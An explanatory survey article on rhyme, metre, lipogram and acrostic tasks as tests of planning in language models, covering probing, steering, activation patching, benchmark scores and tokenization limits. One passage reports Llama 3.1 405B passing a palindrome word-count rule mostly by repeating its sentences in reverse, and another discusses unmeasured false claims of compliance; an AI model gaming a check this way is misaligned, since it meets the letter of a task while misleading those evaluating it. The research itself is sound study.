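# Constrained writing tasks as tests of planning and search in language models

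## What is a constrained writing task, and what would count as planning in it?

A constrained writing task requires text that makes sense and also obeys a formal rule about sound, spelling or length. Rhymed verse is the most familiar example. Researchers now set these tasks for large language models, which write from left to right in small pieces. A rule such as "the second line must rhyme with the first" restricts a word that the model will reach only later. When the rhyme comes out right, the model may have chosen the word in advance or only on reaching it, and the finished line can look the same in both cases.

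### The tasks and where their rules bind

A *rhyming couplet* is a pair of lines whose last words end in the same sounds. Much of this research starts from one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

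*Metre* governs the pattern of syllables. Koziev (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Meter and Rhyme in Russian Generative and Human-Authored Poetry*, describes it as the correct alternation of stressed and unstressed syllables. Much English verse also alternates them, as in "The rain had stopped before the village woke", where every second syllable is stressed. Other forms count syllables and ignore stress. An English haiku usually has lines of five, seven and five syllables. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) includes one about prison, by the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, that begins "Cold stone walls confine".

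A *lipogram* leaves out a chosen letter. For example, "A small dog ran across our lawn" has no e. In an *acrostic*, the first letters of the lines spell a word, so the lines of a poem spelling CAT might start with "Clouds", "Along" and "Thunder". A *fixed-length* task sets an exact number of words, syllables or characters. "The train left the station before dawn" would meet a seven-word requirement.

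Test designers have added many variants. One rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is a terminal acrostic, in which the last word of each sentence supplies the next letter of a hidden word. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists rules from IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, that require a paragraph with only one type of vowel, words whose initials run through the alphabet, or three sentences that have the same number of characters and share no words.

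These rules differ in the point at which a text can break them, and that decides how much a writer gains from looking ahead.

| Where the rule binds | Task | Example of a rule | Need to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every letter | Lipogram | No word contains the letter e | Slight: each word passes or fails alone |
| At the start of a line | Acrostic | The lines begin with C, A and T | Slight: the letter is due at once, though the line before must leave room for it |
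| At the end of a line | Rhyme, terminal acrostic | Line two rhymes with "grab it" | Strong: the earlier words must lead to one of a few endings |
| Over the whole text | Metre, fixed length | The line has exactly twelve syllables | Grows towards the end, as the room runs out |

A program that blocks every word containing an e will produce a valid lipogram with no foresight. Producing good prose this way is harder, because a sentence can reach a point where only "the" will do. A rhyme can fail only at the last word, when the rest of the line is already in place. For example, a line that has to rhyme with "grab it" can still end on "rabbit" if it begins "His hunger was like a starving", but has hardly any way to rhyme if it begins "His hunger was as big as the whole". The difficulty also depends on the sound. English has dozens of words ending in -ight and very few that rhyme with "grab it",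 so a writer with no plan will often find a rhyme for -ight but seldom for "grab it". Metre falls between lipograms and rhyme, because a writer can check each syllable as it comes but must also end the line on the right beat.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, similarly separate rules that a system can enforce from a limited record of the text so far from rules whose exact enforcement depends on all the ways the text might still end. Exact rhyme and exact syllable count belong to the second group, and Pachet and Roy connect this with the near misses that models often produce, such as a half-rhyme or a line one syllable out. Their proofs concern finding the single most probable valid text, or drawing valid texts with exactly the right probabilities. Both are much harder than writing one good couplet, so the proofs do not show that a model must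 plan to rhyme.

### How a model writes one token at a time

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. According to Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the list at the first layer records little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next token. In between, a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model then assigns a probability to every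 token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model cannot look ahead at later words, because they do not exist yet, but it can compute something about a later word and store the result in its activations. Later positions can access those activations, so a candidate rhyme computed at the end of line one would remain available throughout line two. A model that outputs one token at a time may therefore still compute more than one token ahead.

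### Improvisation and planning

To complete the carrot couplet, a model must write a line that rhymes with "grab it" and follows sensibly from a man grabbing a carrot. Under *improvisation*, the model writes "His", "hunger", "was" and so on because each word suits the text so far, and it picks a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Under *planning*, it picks "rabbit" before it writes "His" and chooses the words in between to lead to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use this couplet to set out the contrast in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*.

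A model may be able to complete a rhyme by improvising. Mentions of carrots and hunger already make "rabbit" a likely word, and the model can use topic and sound together to choose it at the last step, without preparation. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku but instead found evidence of planning, though they could identify a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

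### Reading activations

A correct rhyme fits both accounts, so researchers examine the activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, that individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A single number in an activation therefore rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one recognisable concept, such as "rabbit" or "rhymes with -ight".

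One tool for finding them is a *transcoder*, an auxiliary model that learns to reproduce part of a network's computation while using only a few features on any given input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. The labels are human interpretations of this evidence, and a transcoder can miss features altogether.

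A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) train a linear probe on many couplets, pairing the model's activation at the line break after the first line with the word on which the model later ended the second. The probe multiplies the activation *h* by a table of learned weights *W*, adds an offset *b*, and converts the result into a probability for every token, written softmax(*Wh* + *b*). If the probe predicts the final word well on couplets outside its training set, the activation at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme.

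A later token can be predictable from a model's earlier activations simply because the process that produces it is regular. A probe that predicts the token therefore doesn't prove that the model planned it, though some earlier studies took it as proof. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the model's activation at 2, a probe could learn to predict that 8 will appear three numbers later. But the model doesn't write 4 or 6 in order to reach 8. It adds two each time, which is enough to make 8 predictable.

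A probe can similarly succeed on couplets without detecting a plan. If the first line ends in "fright", the activation at the line break may carry the sound of that word merely because attention has copied it there. The sound narrows down the possible endings of line two, so a probe that predicts the ending will beat chance even if the model never uses that copy and attends to "fright" again when it produces the last word.

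### Changing activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the information and watch the output. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to an activation. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, build such directions for *rhyme families*, sets of words that all rhyme with one another. They run a model on 85 first lines from one family and 85 from another, average the activations at a fixed position near the end of the line, and subtract:

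steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the target family − average for the original family)

They add this vector at only one token, then let the model continue. Without the vector, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, followed a first line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector towards the -ight rhyme family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They added the vector before the second line began, and it changed the middle of that line as well as the end.

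Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define *activation patching* as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that setting, to account for the difference between the two cities, whereas if it stays "Rome", the information that mattered was elsewhere. Ma and Rui do the same with couplets, copying an activation from a line with one rhyme into a line with another. A *planning site* is a token position and layer where such a swap changes the planned word or its sound.

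Evidence of planning has to come from a change made well before the rhyme word, such as one at the line break. If a researcher pushes a model towards "green" at the last position before the rhyme and the model writes "green", the experiment has only influenced the choice of the next token. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that such a result is compatible with improvisation.

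### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a model's internal representations cause, and they set two conditions. *Forward planning* requires a representation that causes the model to produce a particular token or concept at some point after the next token. *Backward planning* requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that suits that token or concept.

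In their smallest example, a model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with two words, "an accountant". The article comes first, but its form depends on the noun. If a feature for "accountant" is active after "is" and pushes the model towards "an" over "a", both conditions hold.

A model can also meet one condition without meeting another. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning. But the model would almost certainly have written "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no evidence that the representation of "Austin" influenced that word.

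Other groups define planning slightly differently, which matters when their results seem to clash. Maar and colleagues accept a representation of some property of the goal, such as its rhyme family, so a model could plan an -ight ending without having picked "night" or "light". They call backward planning successful only if the words leading up to the goal make it more likely, as "bathed in a golden" does for "light". Nainani and colleagues require more in a single test: suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one word on the way to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. They also use a "can't say" class for cases where the goal word already appears in the prompt or the intervention makes the model write nonsense, since disrupting the whole sentence would remove the planned word anyway.

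So far, this section has discussed *latent planning*, which takes place in a model's activations and is not written out. Maar and colleagues call it implicit planning. Many current models can also plan in writing. Before writing the couplet, such a model may list "rabbit" and "habit" in notes, choose one and sketch a line. This *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, becomes part of the model's input, so a plan in the notes can guide the couplet without any long-range plan in the activations.

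*Search*, as distinct from planning, means producing or considering several continuations, comparing them and dropping those that fail. A model can plan without searching if it settles on the first rhyme it finds and writes towards it. Search can also happen without any planning by the model, as when a program asks an improvising model for fifty couplets and keeps one that rhymes. Programs can also backtrack to an earlier word after a dead end, or use *constrained decoding*, in which software outside the model blocks or reweights tokens so that the text obeys the rule. A good result from such a system may depend little on the model's own planning.

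### Why researchers use these tasks

In an ordinary story, nobody can say which later word the writer was aiming at, or whether there was one. The target is much clearer in a rhyming couplet. Maar and colleagues choose rhyme because general principles predict what kind of word must come and where, but the words just before it do not determine it. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, far enough that a model with a plan could choose different words leading up to the rhyme than a model without one.

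A program can check whether an output meets the constraints. Hanna and Ameisen look up the last word of each line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a machine-readable list of English pronunciations, and compare the vowels and final consonants. Koziev's software marks stress and detects rhyme in Russian verse. Checking letters or lengths takes a few lines of code, so researchers can score thousands of outputs without a human judge. Ma and Rui warn that the dictionary does not cover every valid rhyme, and none of these checks can distinguish a good poem from a bad one that also meets the constraints.

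The goal is also easy to swap. A researcher can replace an -ing ending with an -ight ending, or an accountant with a biologist, and leave the rest of the task almost unchanged. If the model had been writing towards the old goal, the earlier words should change too. "An" should become "a" before "biologist", and the bird's song should be replaced by a subject that lets the line end in "light". If only the last word changes, the swap shows control over the ending but doesn't show how the model reached it.

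## How well do current models rhyme, scan, avoid letters and write acrostics?

Published scores for these tasks range from almost no valid poems to almost no errors, depending on the rule, the language and the age of the model. The most recent results concern spelling and layout. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports August 2026 tests in which GPT-5.5 passed 98% of prompts that set a single formal rule. Most scores for rhyme and metre come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

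### Rhyme

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), Walsh, Preus and Gronski analysed 5,760 English poems in 24 forms and styles, half by GPT-3.5 and half by GPT-4. They used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary to find lines that rhymed. About 90% of each model's poems contained at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of a sample of human poems. On average, 65% of the lines in a GPT-4 poem rhymed, compared with 29% in a human poem.

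Both models therefore rhymed readily, even in forms that do not call for rhyme. The figures do not measure how often a model followed the required rhyme scheme, since a sonnet with one rhyming pair counts towards the 90%. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of sound knowledge in Chinese, similarly notes that earlier studies of poems and lyrics tested rhyming only tangentially, and it includes a task in which models must write rhyming sentences.

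In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) ran a much stricter test in Modern Greek. They asked each of three models for 26 short poems, specifying the type of rhyme for every poem, and a program then worked out the sounds and stress of the line endings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote one valid poem (3.8%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o wrote none.

Many of the rejected poems did rhyme. The requests specified which syllable carried the stress, and often finer details, such as whether the consonant before the stressed vowel should match. When asked for a plain rhyme, Claude Sonnet 3.7 paired *skliró* ("hard") with *thisavró* ("treasure"), which the program rejected because the shared r made it a "rich" rhyme. Other poems failed to rhyme. Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired *agapó* ("I love") with *xéro* ("I know"), which end in the same vowel but are stressed on different syllables. When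 the program reported the errors it found and let the models try again up to 15 times, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 73.1%. It then succeeded on all six requests that specified only the position of the stress, so the finer details account for much of the difficulty.

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning only for identifying rhymes, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps a model write them. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 7.7% to 50.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 53.8% to 46.2%.

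### Metre and syllable counts

Models do well at short forms with a fixed count. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) accepts a haiku if it has 5, 7 and 5 morae (units of sound; a long vowel counts as two) and a suitable season word. Gemini 2.5 met both conditions every time, GPT-5 91.7% of the time, and even Gemma 2B, a very small model, 83.3% of the time.

Walsh and colleagues read 144 English poems by each model and noted each one's main rhythm. About 53% of GPT-4's poems and 74% of GPT-3.5's were mainly iambic, meaning that unstressed and stressed syllables alternated, compared with just under 40% of the human poems. Like the rhyme results, these percentages show what the models tend to write, though Walsh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's lower figure may reflect a better ability to avoid iambs in forms that do not use them, such as haiku and free verse.

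Sanskrit verse has exact rules that a program can check. In the *anushtubh* metre, a verse has four quarters of eight syllables each. The fifth syllable of every quarter must be light and the sixth heavy. The seventh must be heavy in the first and third quarters and light in the second and fourth. *Chandomitra* (Jagadeeshan, Bhatia et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on turning 1,421 English passages into such verses, with one worked example in the prompt. The model obeyed every rule in 31% of its verses. Another 22% had the required 32 syllables but broke the pattern of light and heavy, and 27% were one or two syllables too long or too short.

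The rules fix 12 of a verse's 32 syllables as light or heavy. If light and heavy syllables were equally likely at each of those positions, only about one 32-syllable verse in 4,000 would fit the pattern by chance, yet 59% of GPT-4o's 32-syllable verses did. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good deal about the metre but could not apply it reliably. The other models tested were all small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

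Classical Chinese *ci* poems follow named templates that set the number of lines, the characters per line, the rhymes and a pattern of two tone classes, level and oblique. *CCiV* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 300 prompts covering 30 templates and collected three poems per prompt. The table gives the percentage of poems with exactly the right number of lines and line lengths. For the first two columns of results, the prompt gave only the template's name and a theme. For the last, it spelled out the whole template.

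| Model | Name only, standard form | Name only, any historical variant | Full template in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.7 | 80.3 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 39.0 | 50.7 | 78.7 |

Qwen-Max's score doubled when the prompt included the template, so it made many of its earlier errors because it either had not learned the form or did not retrieve it. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did only slightly better than GPT-4o, which does not, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

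### Lipograms

The best-known test of language models on lipograms is *Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which used three small models, T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter e. None of the finished versions contains an e, but a filter blocked every token with that letter, so the result is little evidence of how well the models can avoid the letter on their own. When an early prompt simply asked for text without e, the models often deleted the letter from words instead of finding other words.

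Llama 3 produced the best version, with about as many grammatical errors as Fitzgerald's original, but it lost some of the meaning. In the novel's opening sentence, the narrator recalls a piece of advice from his father that he has thought about ever since. In Llama 3's version, the father "has always had a lot of wisdom to pass on to his son", with no mention of a particular piece of advice.

By 2026 some models could avoid a letter without a filter. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* introduces Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a benchmark that gave 15 models some 4,500 prompts, each combining one to twelve of 36 rules. Its lipogram rule bans a letter ranked between fifth and fifteenth in English frequency, which is easier than banning e. Together, the models followed this rule 47% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but they differed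 widely. Across the whole benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B broke it 511 times in the body of its answers and GPT-5.5 only 8 times.

### Acrostics

CSE includes the usual acrostic, built here from the first letters of sentences, and the terminal acrostic, built from their last words. Models wrote the usual kind correctly 99% of the time when it was the only rule, and the terminal kind 39% of the time. Grok 4.1 passed only 0.2% of the terminal acrostic prompts.

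Both rates were about half as high when *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* averaged them over all prompts, including those with many rules. They were 50% for the usual acrostic and 20% for the terminal one. Many acrostic failures seem to come from writing the wrong number of sentences rather than from getting the letters wrong. An acrostic of a five-letter word needs exactly five sentences, and models that failed the acrostic rule tended to fail a separate rule on sentence count in the same answer.

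### Where the scores mislead

Gaps in a pronouncing dictionary affect syllable counts as well as rhymes. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) scores haiku with the CMU dictionary and estimates the syllable count of any missing word, so an unusual word can make a correct line fail or an incorrect line pass. Dictionaries also don't show whether a word is stressed in a particular line. Walsh and colleagues point to Tennyson's line "I cannot rest from travel: I will drink", in which the first "I" is unstressed and the second stressed.

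Near rhymes cause a similar problem. One GPT-4 poem pairs "lens" with "begins" and "chime" with "online". Walsh and colleagues marked the poem by hand and counted both pairs as rhymes, but a program that requires identical sounds from the last stressed vowel onwards would reject them. Both standards are defensible, but the choice between them can determine whether a model appears to rhyme well or poorly.

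Strict and partial scoring can also rate the same text very differently. An essay with one forbidden letter fails a lipogram test, although nearly every word in it obeys the rule. In CSE, the average partial score for lipograms was almost 49 percentage points higher than the pass rate. *Shaer* (2026), a system for writing Arabic poetry, uses two measures of metre that differ in the same way. A classifier estimates the probability that each verse follows the requested metre. One measure takes a majority vote over the verses, and the other takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. A poem with three verses that score 0.9 and a fourth that scores 0.01 passes the vote, but its geometric mean is only 0.29.

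Partial scores can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models find tones harder than line lengths, partly because almost every tone score is lower than the matching structure score. But they give a poem with the wrong structure a tone score of zero, so the tone score could never have been higher. GPT-4o scored 55.3% for structure and 49.4% for tone. Dividing the tone score by the structure score suggests that, in poems with the correct structure, about 89% of the characters had the right tone. That is better than 49.4% implies, but it still leaves five or six wrong tones in a poem of 50 characters.

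Zhao and colleagues also found that many poems that failed against the standard template matched another legitimate historical version of it. Accepting those versions raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by almost 19 points.

Text around the answer can also lower a score. Some models in CSE wrote an essay with no j and then added a note saying they had avoided the letter j. An audit of an earlier version of the benchmark found scoring problems in about 10% of 55,962 recorded failures, and notes of this kind caused almost two-thirds of those problems. The benchmark now scores only the text that a model marks as its final answer. Refusals still tend to fail lipogram checks, because they usually name the banned letter. Of GPT-5.5's 58 lipogram failures, 50 were refusals.

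A model can also meet a formal constraint almost perfectly and still write poorly. Jagadeeshan and colleagues forced a small translation model to follow the Sanskrit metre by blocking every token that would break it, and 99.86% of its verses were metrically perfect. Three Sanskrit scholars rated a sample 2.1 out of 5 for faithfulness to the English, compared with 3.8 for a model that had trained on Sanskrit verse but wrote without the block. Automatic measures of meaning may miss such a difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared each paragraph of *Gatsby* with its rewritten version on a scale where an identical text scores 1. Llama 3's versions scored 0.71, but deleting every e, which gives "my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars", still scored 0.61.

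### Recurring failures

Models often write in a more familiar form than the one requested. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentaries, it wrote five four-line stanzas in rhyming pairs with a mostly iambic beat. Four-line stanzas made up 60% of all the stanzas in GPT-4's poems and 17% of those in the human sample. GPT-4 could keep to a well-established length, and all but a few of its sonnets had exactly 14 lines. But its limericks had a median of 25 lines, often because it wrote several in a row. In the Greek tests, models likewise often stressed the second-last syllable when they should have stressed the third-last. In the Chinese tests, they wrote a more popular variant when they should have written a standard *ci* form.

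Models may also follow a rule at first and then lapse, but this seems to be less common in lipograms than one might expect. In CSE, about 70% of failed lipograms first used the banned letter in the first fifth of the text. Claude 4.7 Opus's failures typically came almost at once, which suggests that it had not applied the rule in those answers at all. GPT-5.4 Pro's few failures typically came more than 40% of the way through, which fits a lapse better.

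Models have the most consistent trouble with combined rules. COLLIE, a benchmark Yao and colleagues released in 2023, was an early demonstration. According to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, COLLIE builds its rules from a formal grammar and bases them on existing texts, so the rules are known to have a natural solution. Models did worse on combined rules than on single ones. But COLLIE's combinations were fixed, so it could not measure how quickly success falls as more rules are added.

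CSE measures that decline directly. Averaged over all 15 models, the chance of meeting any given rule in a prompt with *k* rules is close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

so each extra rule reduces it by about 8% of its previous value. With eight rules, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight together only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better than the average, and it met every rule in more than half of the prompts up to a total of six rules.

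*Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026), a system built for classical Chinese verse, shows that a poem can fail even when most of its parts are right. All 80 of its test poems had the right length and rhyme. In eight-line poems with five characters to a line, 93% of the lines had a correct tonal pattern, but only 25% of whole poems did. If 20 of the 80 poems were of this type, 11 of their 160 lines were faulty, so at least nine poems had no faulty line. Only five poems passed, so at least four must have broken the rules on how the tones of neighbouring lines relate.

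Rules about form can also compete with requirements for content. A task in *GIM* (2026) requires five explanations of the infinite monkey theorem, each exactly 100 words long, for readers ranging from a child to an expert. Leading models averaged 0.31 out of 1. They tended either to tailor the explanations to their readers but miss the word count, or to hit 100 words but make the five versions too similar.

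Some models use a trick to meet the literal wording of a rule. One CSE rule requires the word counts of successive sentences to read the same forwards and backwards. In 83% of its passes on this rule, Llama 3.1 405B wrote some sentences and then repeated them in reverse order.

There is less evidence on false claims of compliance, because most tests score only the text, not what the model says about it. One CSE rule comes close to testing for them by requiring a text to include a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Models passed 22% of the time when this was the only rule. A text could fail by stating a false count or by omitting the sentence, so the rate of false claims is unknown.

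### What the output can show about planning

Lipograms and ordinary acrostics require little planning ahead, so passing either is weak evidence of planning. A model may also pass from memory. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about classical Chinese poems, using both historical poems and 1,406 recent ones by living writers who followed the same rules. On tasks such as matching couplets and identifying authors, models including Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 to 50 percentage points lower on the recent poems, while human experts did about equally well on both. These tasks test understanding rather than writing, but a model that writes a flawless line in an old form may similarly be adapting one it has seen.

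Zhang and colleagues also asked models to put the shuffled lines of a poem back in order, which they describe as a test of global planning. Gemini 3 Pro reached 36% with expert guidance in the prompt, compared with 48% for human experts. Because the prompt contains every line, the task requires arranging existing text rather than choosing an ending before writing the words that lead to it.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o may have written Sanskrit verses with 31 or 33 syllables because it never looked ahead, or because it aimed at the right ending and miscounted on the way. A model may also fail because it lacks knowledge of sounds or letters, or because it runs out of tokens. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second place in CSE when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its written reasoning had been using up the tokens it needed for its answer.

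*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* describes an experiment in which Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were told to plan before writing. With eight rules, the fitted curves give a pass rate per rule of about 64% with or without the plan. The instruction may have made no difference because planning was not the bottleneck, or because the models already planned as much as was useful.

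The success rate is 99% for acrostics that spell the hidden word with the first letter of each sentence, but 39% for terminal acrostics, which use the first letter of each sentence's last word. The two tasks use similar hidden words and require the same number of sentences. Models may do worse on terminal acrostics because they struggle to prepare for a distant word, or because they have had little practice with a form that may be rare in the training data. Even a correct terminal acrostic would not prove that the model had planned, since it could keep adding to each sentence until a word with the right first letter happened to fit, and then stop.

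## Which failures come from tokens and not from a lack of planning?

However well it plans, a model will write poor lipograms if it cannot tell which words contain an e, and poor couplets if it cannot tell which words rhyme. Tokens are a common explanation for such gaps, and they do make some judgements about words harder because they carry no direct record of letters or sounds. But models learn much of the missing information during training, and newer models make far fewer spelling mistakes even though they still process tokens.

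### How a tokenizer cuts up a word

Most language models split text into tokens using *byte-pair encoding*. Before training a model, its developers run a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single characters or bytes and joins the pair that most often occurs side by side into one unit. In English, "t" and "h" might join first. The program then counts again with "th" as a unit, so a later round may join "th" and "e" into "the". It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Maar and colleagues list sizes from 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 to 262,000 for Gemma 3. To split new text, the tokenizer repeats the same joins in the same order. Common words usually end up whole, while rarer ones stay in pieces.

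*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of simple operations on characters, gives a real example. Google's Gemma 4 31B receives "undeclared" as three tokens, unde|cl|ared. Each token reaches the model as an identification number, which the model uses to look up a list of learned values. The number for "ared" doesn't show that the token has four letters or that one of them is an e. The tokens also don't match the word's three syllables, un-de-clared, since the first token covers two syllables and the last syllable is split across two tokens.

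The input also doesn't include how a word sounds. "Undeclared" rhymes with "paired" but not with "infrared", which ends in the same four letters, and the model has to learn this from other text. When Larni and colleagues asked Gemma 4 how many letters "undeclared" has, it answered 11 instead of 10.

### What models learn about spelling

Training text offers many clues to spelling. Some of it spells words out, and the tokenizer may split related words differently, so the same letters appear in several groupings. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) reviews earlier work on this. In 2022, Kaushal and Mahowald used probes to find individual letters in each token's embedding, and they attributed this knowledge to the varied ways tokenizers split related strings.

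Models can encode how often a letter occurs in a word and still give the wrong count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this count from the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers on words outside their training set. The researchers also had the models complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where 1, 2 and 3 were correct equally often. The models did little better than guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1.

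Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress a count the model has already worked out. They converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer and found that the wrong number became stronger near the final layer. But they examined only about 100 cases, all of which ended in a wrong answer, so some shift toward the wrong number is to be expected. Activation patching gave limited support, since one component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B also worked against the correct answer. The probe results are stronger evidence, and they show that a model can have the information and still answer a spelling question wrongly.

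*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) found a similar gap between spelling a word and using that spelling. It tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on the same kinds of task with letters and with words. In examples quoted by *StochasTok* (2025), the letter task is to add "b" after every "e" in "there", which gives "thebreb", and the word task is to add "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue". The models could spell out common words well. But on insertion, Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower with letters than with words, so its difficulty was with the letters rather than the instruction.

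A model's knowledge of a language may also make familiar words hard to alter. *EXECUTE* (2025), which extends CUTE to other languages and scripts, reports that models did better in languages with less training data. It suggests that what models know about a well-documented language biases them against these artificial edits.

CharBench tests how well models count and locate letters in words of 4 to 10 characters. The seven models tested, the newest from 2024, counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o reached 89%. They correctly gave the position of a letter's first occurrence only 44% of the time, and of its last occurrence 32%.

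Tokens affected the two tasks differently. In the counting task, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average) and correlated more strongly with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). In the locating task, GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25. All of these correlations are modest, but they suggest that tokens interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

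The counting scores may also overstate how well weak models count. Mistral 7B reached 72%, but a letter in a short word usually occurs only once, so a model that always answered 1 would do well. Mistral's accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose, as it would if the model tended to answer 1.

More recent open models do better. Larni and colleagues tested eight, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Given four worked examples in the prompt, models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90% or more when asked to give a word's length, say whether it contains a certain letter, recognise palindromes and pick the longest of several strings. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on word length rose with size, from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion.

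Larni and colleagues also found signs that tokenization still hurts performance. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Random strings look less familiar, but tokenizers split them into shorter pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

They also report that, without worked examples or written reasoning, models gave the correct length for 98% of English words that formed one token but only 46% of those that formed six or more. This second result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer, and Uzan and Pinter found that length itself lowers accuracy. The score on single-token words is surprising because a single token doesn't show the separate letters. Models have apparently learned the lengths of common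 words and have more trouble adding up the pieces of rare ones.

Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026. But GPT-5.5 passed 98% of prompts with a single formal rule (see the previous section), so tokens are unlikely to be a general barrier to following spelling-based rules.

### What models learn about sounds

Pronunciation is harder to learn from text because English spelling is an unreliable guide to it. *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested six models on transcribing words, naming rhymes and counting the syllables in sentences. GPT-4 was the best model at rhyming but scored about 17 points below people. Claude 3 Sonnet counted the syllables correctly in 55% of sentences and GPT-4 in 23%, compared with 90% for a human annotator.

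In the pronunciation task, Suvarna and colleagues divided common words according to whether OpenAI's tokenizer kept them whole or split them. GPT-4 transcribed 58% of the whole words correctly and 49% of the split ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, which has a different tokenizer, showed a larger drop, from 65% to 47%. Part of the difference may therefore come from some other property of the split words, such as length or irregular spelling, rather than from tokens.

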